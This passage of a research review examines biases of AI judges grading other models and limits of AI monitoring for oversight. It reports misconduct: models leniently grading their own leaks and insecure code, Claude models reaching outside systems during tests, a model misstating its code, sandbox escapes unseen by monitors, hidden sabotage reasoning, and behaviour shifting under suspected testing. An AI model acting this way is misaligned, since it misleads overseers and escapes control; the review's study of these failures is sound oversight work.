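This is never more than 50 percent. Now suppose that the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q. Its verdict reverses if it picks the same position both times:

q² + (1 − q)²

A rate of 78.8 percent corresponds to a q of about 0.88, so the Gemma judge behaved much like one that picks the first answer 88 percent of the time regardless of content. The rates for Llama and Qwen could reflect either indecision or a milder preference for one position.

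Used alone, the Gemma judge disagreed with the balanced panel of four on 58.3 percent of comparisons, mostly because of the order in which each pair was shown. A tester who shows each pair only once can't separate this effect from family preference, and could mistake it for extreme family preference.

Counting reversals as ties removes the effect of order, but it also discards any family preference in those comparisons. Among comparisons with a consistent verdict, the related judge's advantage was 21.1 points. This suggests that 6.7 points may understate the effect of family when a judge's verdict is consistent, but 21.1 points isn't a corrected estimate, because some judges, such as Qwen, account for a disproportionate share of the consistent comparisons.

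### Other judges, including newer ones

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) included proprietary models and used human scores to control for answer quality. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. Three trained annotators and all nine models then rated the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness. The researchers modeled each judge's rating as a linear function of the human score, plus one bonus for the judge's own answers and another for answers from other models in its family. Each judge had its own intercept and slope to allow for differences in leniency.

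Claude and GPT judges overrated models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The effect was small, but most average ratings were between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.02 could change which model ranked higher.

The Llama result is roughly in line with *Who Judges Matters*, where Llama had the smallest effect. The contrast between families is less certain. *Play Favorites* compares answers within each judge's ratings and uses human scores to adjust for differences in quality. Those scores were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, so the bonuses probably still reflect some real differences in quality. That would make strong families look biased and weak ones look neutral, as Qwen and Yi did. The bonuses for Claude and GPT persisted when *Play Favorites*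 dropped the two weakest models and when it replaced the human scores with model ratings, so noise is unlikely to explain them entirely.

The same difficulty affects evidence on newer judges. Pombal and colleagues also calculated their self-preference ratio using relatives' failures instead of the judge's own. On code, the ratio was 11.9 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, and 1.6 and 1.7 for the two Claude 4.5 judges. GPT-OSS-120B's only relative was GPT-5, whose failures it judged more leniently than its own, perhaps because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot. On medical conversations, the Claude ratios were about 0.9 and the Llama ratios were below 0.8, so these judges were stricter with their relatives.

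In Pombal and colleagues' medical scores, several judges seem to have been too generous to Gemma 3 4B, whatever their family. After adjustment for general leniency, the two larger Gemma judges overrated it by 3.1 and 4.4 points out of 100, the two Llama judges by 3.2 and 3.3, and the two smaller Qwen judges by 4.1 and 4.9. The Gemma judges' overrating may therefore not reflect family preference.

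Smaller checks in other studies give mixed results. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares judges on feedback from the same set of model families. The Gemma judge favored models from its own family by 3.8 points and the Llama judge favored its own by 2.6, while the Qwen judge marked its own down by 2.8. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compares two broader types of model, those that write one word after another and diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once. Two of its six judges marked down text from their own type. Family preference is therefore common but not universal, and a family's result on one task does not reliably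 predict its result on another.

### Similarity without a shared origin

Two models can also be alike without belonging to the same family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models that make the same mistakes as they do. Two accurate models agree often just by being right, so the researchers defined a measure they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

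κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For multiple-choice questions, c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to the options. The chance level, c_exp, is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two and errors spread evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, κ is about 0.28.

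Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge marked right, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

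A judge can overrate similar models because it makes the same mistakes they do, even if it has no preference for them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used each judge's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. The grading depended only on whether answers matched, so a wrong answer counted as correct when the judge had given the same one.

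Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A Claude judge might also be lenient toward Kimi K3, which detectors often mistake for Claude, but similar style is weak evidence of shared errors.

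### Whether errors become more alike as ability rises

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity to models in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks tested, more accurate models were more similar to one another. If this pattern continues, independent judges will become harder to find while people increasingly rely on model judges.

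Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a simpler measure, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, that share averaged 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random errors. Sharing a developer added 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was 13.5 points higher. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the two effects were closer, at 6.6 points for sharing a developer and 5.0 for accuracy.

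An alternative explanation is that some questions have one especially tempting wrong option. Strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors would mostly be on questions like these. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because strong models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that agreement beyond chance shrinks when the baseline allows some questions to be harder than others. That weakens claims about how much models have in common, but doesn't directly refute the trend. Goel and colleagues found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

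More recent evidence does not settle whether the trend continues. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seems to contradict it. On commonsense problems, the weaker open-weight models shared the most failures, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the other models. But the comparison uses raw overlap, the number of items both models fail divided by the number that at least one fails. Weaker models would overlap more on this measure even if their errors were independent. Two models that each fail 80 percent of items would have an overlap of about 67 percent, compared with 11 percent for two that each fail 20 percent.

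Evidence that models from different developers share errors is easier to find. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. The figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

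Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared errors than model family. They measured how much better two models' answers to chat prompts compress together than apart, after removing the part explained by length and the mix of characters. Among 38 models from 20 providers, pairs whose text was less alike by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was modest (−0.22) with accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed. The result suggests that testers could look for a suitable judge by comparing text samples, without an answer key. Because the analysis controls for accuracy, it doesn't test whether stronger models make more similar errors.

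### How much a judge from another family helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activity of each of 15 open-weight models, whether the model treated a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

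The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims they both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces that share to 6.8 percent. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family, at least for catching false claims. On some tasks, family may not predict shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of models from the same family were not detectably more similar than those of other pairs.

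These results concern facts and answer quality. In evaluations of behavior, a judge that is lenient toward its own habits could also be lenient toward other models that share them. For example, a judge that tends to treat questions as instructions might not mark this as a fault in a coding agent. The risk is practical because Bloom compares Claude with its competitors, and the judge that agreed best with people in Bloom's validation was a Claude model.

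A tester could check for family preference by having judges from different families score the same transcripts. A judge scoring from 1 to 10 can be lenient to every model, so a_j is no longer zero and the tester has to compare the gaps between models' scores instead of the raw scores. Suppose a Claude judge gives average deception scores of 2 to Claude and 4 to GPT, while a GPT judge gives them 4 and 5. Both judges rate GPT as more deceptive, but the gap is 2 points for the Claude judge and 1 for the GPT judge. The extra point is consistent with family preference, but it could come from either judge. To find out which is wrong, the tester would need people to score some of the transcripts.

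## What changes when a judge is told who wrote the text

A Claude judge that scores Claude leniently may be reacting to the text or to the author's name. Researchers can isolate the effect of the name by giving a judge the same text twice and changing only the stated author. The label effect is the difference between the two scores:

score(text, author A) − score(text, author B)

The text's quality and style are the same both times, as is the judge's skill at assessing them, so none of these can explain the difference. This avoids most of the problems that make self-preference hard to measure.

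A Claude judge that is told "Claude wrote this" may score the text differently because it knows the text is its own, or because of Claude's reputation. If GPT and Gemini judges give the same bonus to text with Claude's name on it, the cause is probably reputation.

### Judging choices instead of prose

For the main task in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, character, setting or style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for writing a single story, and repeated this 30 times. Nobody wrote the stories. The same ten models then acted as judges and saw only the lists of chosen sentences, so they had no writing style to recognize. The study also used no model names.

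The lists still differed by model. A simple classifier that compared each list with the most similar ones identified the right model 50.7 percent of the time, versus 10 percent by chance. A judge could therefore favor its own lists because they matched its preferences.

In the first experiment, each judge scored all 300 lists three times without any information about who had chosen them. It gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, for coherence, for how much the constraints depended on one another, and for whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten judges gave their own lists higher average scores than other models' lists. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's lists highly. To separate quality from favoritism, Chae and colleagues estimated

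score = β₀ + β_S × own + judge + selector + list

where "own" is 1 if the judge chose the list and 0 if another model did. As in the earlier breakdown of family preference, the judge and selector terms account for severity and general quality. The list term accounts for repeated ratings of the same list. Self-preference is β_S.

β_S was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On every criterion, those two judges gave at least 81 percent of their ratings to two neighboring scores. Because such a judge rates almost nothing as poor, it will seem to overrate its own lists if the other judges rate them as poor.

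The exclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that every judge was neutral. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average was still 0.18, but the interval now included zero (−0.08 to 0.44). The effect's standard deviation across judges was 0.41. The judges show no clear shared bias, but some may favor their own choices and others may mark them down.

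### The effect of "your own"

The second experiment added authorship labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of lists that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. Each pair had one list by the judge and one by another model. The judge then scored every list twice, once with the list labeled "your own selection" and once with it attributed to "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

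Lists scored about 0.43 points higher when they were labeled as the judge's own than when they were labeled as another model's, and the real source made no detectable difference. Lists labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. Lists labeled as another model's averaged 4.48 when the label was true and 4.50 when it was false.

| Judge | Own lists minus others' lists, blind | Change from blind score with "your own" | Change from blind score with "another language model" |
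|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

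All ten judges gave higher scores when a list was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled "another language model". The label effect was largest for Qwen3.6-35B, at 0.65 points, although in blind judging it scored its own lists 0.90 points below other models' lists. So a judge can score a list higher because the prompt calls it the judge's own, even if it gives its own lists lower scores in blind judging.

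The total effect is more certain than how it splits into a bonus and a penalty, because the blind prompt didn't mention an author, and mentioning one might change scores regardless of who it is. Llama's scores fell under both labels.

The label effect can't come from familiarity, because the lists were identical. Chae and colleagues suggest that judges respond to any sign that work is their own, whether they recognize it themselves or read it in a label. That would connect the result to earlier findings on self-recognition, but Chae and colleagues tested only the label and call the connection speculative. The blind result is weak evidence about ordinary text, where a judge has far more to recognize.

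To test the label effect on written work, the researchers had the ten models write 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. As a share of the scale, that is less than a third of the effect on story lists. The label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Novel projects are often harder to carry out, so judges may have rated the proposals less feasible because they considered them more novel. No humans have validated the rubric for story lists. This matters little for comparing labels, but it means nobody knows which scores were more accurate.

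### When the label is a well-known name

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025) tested the effect of real model names. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then picked the best post for each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts with no names attached, with the true names and with two sets of false names.

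Gemini picked its own posts 45 percent of the time when no names were shown, 11 percent when the posts had Gemini's name on them, and 51 percent when they had Claude's. Claude picked its own posts 47 percent of the time when no names were shown, 60 percent when they had Claude's name, and 18 percent when they had Gemini's. Scores for the three qualities moved in the same direction but much less, by at most 12 points out of 100. Informativeness changed the most, and conciseness hardly changed.

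Saraf and colleagues write that, under the first set of false names, judges consistently favored posts they believed to be their own. The figures they give don't support this claim. Gemini favored its own posts, which were labeled as Claude's, and Claude favored its own posts, which were labeled as ChatGPT's.

Reputation explains the results better. In the breakdown used earlier for family preference, b_c now covers the reputation of a name as well as the quality of the posts. When shown the true names, all three judges gave Claude's posts between 54 and 60 percent of their votes, so at most 6 percentage points of Claude's support for itself were specific to Claude as a judge. Gemini gave its own posts only 11 percent of its votes, but that was more than they got from ChatGPT (1 percent) or Claude (none).

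The effect of any one name is hard to estimate from this study because the researchers changed all three at once. Whenever ChatGPT's post carried Claude's name, Claude's post carried Gemini's, so ChatGPT's post could gain votes only because Claude's lost them. The sample of ten titles is also small. It is unclear why Gemini's name did so badly, especially since the models in Bai and colleagues' study placed Gemini among the best writers.

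### Names in a file name

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) changed one name at a time and used newer judges. His first study used four documents he had written without AI, including an exam answer and part of a book. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing from 0 to 10. The file name was either plain or attributed the document to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, "Sergey" or "Chen". Each judge scored each combination 152 times.

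A person wrote all the texts in this study, so it measured how judges reacted to the authors' names without any effect from a preference for their own prose. In a second study, the three model families wrote 90 texts, and the judges scored them under the same names and two others.

| Effect on the score (points out of 10) | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own family's name instead of a rival's, on Popov's texts | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
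| Own family's name instead of a rival's, on own family's texts | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| An AI's name instead of a person's, on AI texts | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Extra score for own family's texts, with no name | +0.34 | −0.28 | +0.55 |

The judges had no consistent preference for their own name, but on the AI-written texts, all three gave slightly lower scores when the name was an AI's instead of a person's. The bottom row shows family preference after allowing for the judge's severity and the writer's general quality. For all three judges, this preference was much larger than the effect of their own name.

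The average effects are small, but the effects on some individual documents are larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher with Claude's name than with a rival's, but scored the book extract 0.56 points lower. With 152 ratings per combination, chance can't explain this difference, though Popov doesn't identify what in the documents caused it. In the second study, only about 18 percent of the variation that names produced in Sonnet's scores was consistent across texts, compared with about 63 percent for the other two judges.

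The effect of a name also seems to depend on how the judge receives the document. The service Popov used removed file names, so he put the name in the prompt with the text. There, Claude's name raised the average score Sonnet gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When he ran Sonnet through Claude's own tools, the name made almost no difference to the score for pasted text and lowered the score for an uploaded file from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an exploratory check on one document and one judge.

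Popov's effects are much smaller than the swings in votes that Saraf and colleagues found. Popov's judges are over a year newer, and a file name is less prominent than a label in the instructions. Choosing a winner also exaggerates small differences, because a tenth of a point can move the whole vote when two posts are nearly tied.

### Anthropic's tests on records of behavior

These studies tested ratings of the quality of work. Anthropic uses Claude models to grade transcripts when it audits new Claude models, so it has run a similar test on ratings of conduct. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes the test. A small Claude model acted as an agent in invented scenarios, and in some of them it did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or increasing its own permissions. Each tested model then used a ten-point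 scale to rate how safely the agent had behaved. The prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model. None of the tested models had produced the transcripts, so they couldn't be recognizing their own work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes four variants of the test. The system prompt either did or didn't tell the grader that it was Claude, and the grader either could or couldn't reason before giving a score. Anthropic included the test again in its *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

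| Grader | Extra points when the prompt named Claude as the author |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Less than 0.1, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not distinguishable from 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not significant |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 |

Older, smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, especially when the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude. The reminder shouldn't change Claude's reputation, so part of Haiku's bias probably came from identifying with the author. Anthropic hasn't reported how GPT or Gemini graders respond to the same labels. Those results would show how much of the remaining bias is due to reputation.

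These results are some of the most relevant for judging dispositions, and they are mostly reassuring. But a bias of a few tenths of a point could decide a close comparison. The three coding models in Lim and Neo's study differed by only 0.15 points in average overeagerness, on a scale from 1 to 10. The improvement has also not been steady, since Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. The test covers only stated authorship, so a grader that scores zero might still be lenient toward transcripts in which it recognizes Claude's habits.

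### Stated and implied authorship

A conversation can also imply who did something without naming anyone. Chat models receive a conversation as alternating user and assistant turns, and the assistant turns are normally their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* compares three ways of asking a model to rate an action. In the baseline, a user presents the action in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

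One experiment used GPT-5's fixes for real software bugs. The researchers ran each project's own tests to see which fixes worked, then measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from failed ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own fixes in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failed fixes.

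GPT-5 spotted these failures in a new conversation, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain its leniency in the other formats. Problem difficulty accounts for much of what earlier studies called self-preference. The format alone doesn't explain the leniency either, because Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's fixes in the same formats, as though Claude had written them. Across models, the effect was strongest when a model rated something it had produced itself, though some shifts also appeared with invented computer-use scenarios.

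Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated an agent's leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after reading malicious instructions hidden in a project. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias.

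Telling the judge who wrote the code had much less effect. The researchers presented insecure code in a new conversation and either attributed it to the judge, attributed it to another model, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average risk scores for these versions typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers conclude that stating the author explicitly doesn't reliably produce the bias.

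The apparent conflict with Chae and colleagues is mostly a matter of scale. Anthropic's largest figure was 0.4 points and Popov's average effects were smaller, so both would fit within that 0.5-point range, as would the proposal study's effect. Only the effect on story lists is larger, equivalent to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Whether a list of story ideas is original is much more a matter of taste than whether code is insecure, so a label may have more influence there. Together, the studies suggest that a stated author usually moves scores slightly, while a conversation in which the judge is the author can move them a great deal.

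It is not yet clear why the conversation has so much influence. Training may reward assistants for staying consistent with what they have already said, which would make a model less likely to condemn an action it has just taken. But consistency alone would not explain why the effect was usually weaker when another model's work was placed in an assistant turn, so the model must be detecting some sign that the work is its own.

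### What hiding the author can fix

Removing names takes little effort and eliminates the effect of stated authorship, including any reputation attached to a name. A tester has to remove them from the transcripts as well as the judge's instructions, because an agent's transcript may contain a system prompt that names the model, or the model may introduce itself to the user.

Hiding the author's name doesn't remove the bias that comes from the text itself, which was larger in Popov's second study. Gemini 4 Argon gave its own family's texts an extra 0.55 points when no author was named, more than three times what the name added. A judge may also guess the author from the style, and nobody seems to have tested whether a guess affects scores as a stated name does. Texts by Kimi K3, which detectors often mistake for Claude's, could help test this. If a Claude judge scored them more generously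 than people did, and the gap was larger when it guessed that Claude was the author, the guess would be a plausible cause.

A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation needs a different remedy, since there may be no name to remove. *Self-Attribution Bias* proposes copying the action into a new conversation and having a user turn ask for the rating. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original conversation. A developer can't check whether the follow-up format is safe by testing it on examples from other models. On GPT-5's fixes, such a test would have given a score of 0.99 for a format in which GPT-5 itself scored 0.92.

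Where names have to stay, a tester can measure their effect by having the judge score the same transcripts under several names. The average effect isn't enough, because a name can affect different transcripts in opposite ways, as Sonnet's reactions to the exam answer and the book extract show. Checking each transcript separately takes many repeated ratings, so removing the names is easier for most purposes.

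## Using peer assessment for oversight

Oversight means keeping track of what AI systems do, before and after release, so that people can step in when something goes wrong. The main argument for using models in this work is that they can review far more material than people can. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained access to outside organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, reviewing them would take one person about 77 years of full-time work.

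Developers also use peer assessments to judge whether a new model is safe to release. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's main broad test of behavior was an automated audit with 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking grade replies from five OpenAI models to roughly 100,000 public conversations, using 19 categories of undesirable behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that after release, one frontier agent typically monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning.

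A judge doesn't have to match a careful human reader to be worth using, because nobody would otherwise read most of these transcripts. But its errors matter more when a developer uses its scores to argue that a model is safe.

### Developers grading their own models

Anthropic mostly grades Claude with Claude. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was both the judge and one of the five models judged. Critics have objected that such grading is circular, for example after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A judge might favor models from its own family or share the target's blind spots. Replacing the judge addresses both concerns, but the developer still chooses the scenarios, the rubric and what to publish.

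In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic used Claude graders to score how even-handedly models responded to pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives, then had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The graders differed most on Llama 4, so the researchers read Llama 4's responses to see why. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, or when one side got a clearly better argued answer, while Claude marked these pairs down.

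This looks more like a disagreement about what "even-handed" means than like favoritism. It still affects the ranking, because a developer whose models write equally detailed answers for both sides benefits from Claude's stricter reading. Anthropic also couldn't set exactly the same threshold for both graders, because Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to possible verdicts, whereas GPT-5 wrote its verdicts out.

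Using another developer's model as the judge can also shift the problem of self-grading from one model to another. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify the behavior of models from six developers. This avoided having Claude grade Claude models, but GPT-5.5 still graded its own behavior.

Another developer's team can choose different scenarios as well as a different judge. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Favoritism can't easily explain results that rate a rival's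 models as equal or better. However, each company used its own methods, so a blind spot in Anthropic's judge could have affected its scores for both companies' models.

Independent reviewers may have too little access to check the grading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models, working only from the report itself (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Reviewers in this position can test a developer's argument without being able to rescore the transcripts behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions.

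### Finding rare behavior

Serious misconduct is usually rare, which changes what a judge's flags mean. Suppose that 1 transcript in 1,000 shows a certain behavior. A judge flags 90 percent of the transcripts that show it and, by mistake, 1 percent of those that don't. For 100,000 transcripts, the expected result is:

| | Behavior present | Behavior absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
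| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are real, or about 8 percent. In general, the share of flags that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is how common the behavior is, s is the judge's catch rate and f is its false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to 999 times as many transcripts as the catch rate does. If 1 transcript in 10 showed the behavior, about 91 percent of the same judge's flags would be real. A validation sample with many clear cases can therefore make flags look far more reliable than they will be in use.

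The flags are very useful for choosing which transcripts people read. Reading all 1,089 flagged transcripts would turn up 90 of the 100 cases, or one for every 12 transcripts, compared with one for every 1,000 from reading at random. But a developer who suspended an agent at every flag would be wrong 11 times out of 12.

A second judge could shorten the list further. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the list would contain 81 real cases and about 10 false alarms. Models tend to share errors, so the actual improvement would probably be smaller.

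People also have to read the flagged transcripts closely. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes skimming transcripts that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations made the grader seem wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misstated which numbers its code used, and the difference was material. A hurried reviewer might have dismissed those flags as false alarms.

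The share of transcripts flagged is a poor estimate of how common the behavior is. In the example it is 1.09 percent, about 11 times the true rate. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for this with

π = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

which gives 0.1 percent. The correction is fragile, however. If the tester assumes a false-alarm rate of 1 percent when it is really 1.1 percent, the estimate doubles to about 0.2 percent. If it is really 0.9 percent, the estimate falls below zero. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 hand-checked transcripts that don't show the behavior. Having people read the flags and count the real cases is usually much easier.

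### When a search finds nothing

The same judge can't establish that a behavior is absent. Suppose the judge screens 100,000 transcripts, and people read every one it flags and find no real case. If the judge catches 90 percent of real cases, the behavior could still occur in up to about 1 transcript in 30,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent interval). At that rate, 100 million conversations would include more than 3,000 cases. Small tests leave much more uncertainty. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario, and a behavior that never appears in 20 runs could still occur about 16 percent of the time.

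These limits assume that the tester knows the catch rate, which is hard to measure when there are few known cases. If a judge has caught 9 of 10 known cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding all four. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may not show how well the search finds other kinds of incident.

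A judge also can't flag a transcript it never receives. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed transcripts from another set of tests with internet access, which turned out to contain the fourth incident.

The catch rate can also fall when the monitored model changes. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos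 5.2 refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A monitor's record against older models may therefore overstate how well it will do against newer ones.

Access to the target's reasoning can help, because a model may describe its work as harmless while reasoning about sabotage. In tests where a model continued sabotage begun earlier in a transcript, AISI found a mismatch between reasoning and action in 65 percent of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A judge that saw only the finished work and the model's summary could easily miss this. But reasoning may not remain dependable evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they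 expected.

### Targets that suspect a test

Even if a judge scores every transcript correctly, the scores can mislead if the target behaves differently in tests. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, so its behavior in those tests may differ from its behavior in use.

Whether a model suspects a test is one of the conditions it acts under, so it can change how often the model breaks a rule. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases, the measured rate will be about 1.4 percent. If it suspects a test in only 5 percent of real conversations, the rate in use will be about 9.6 percent, a gap that a better judge wouldn't close.

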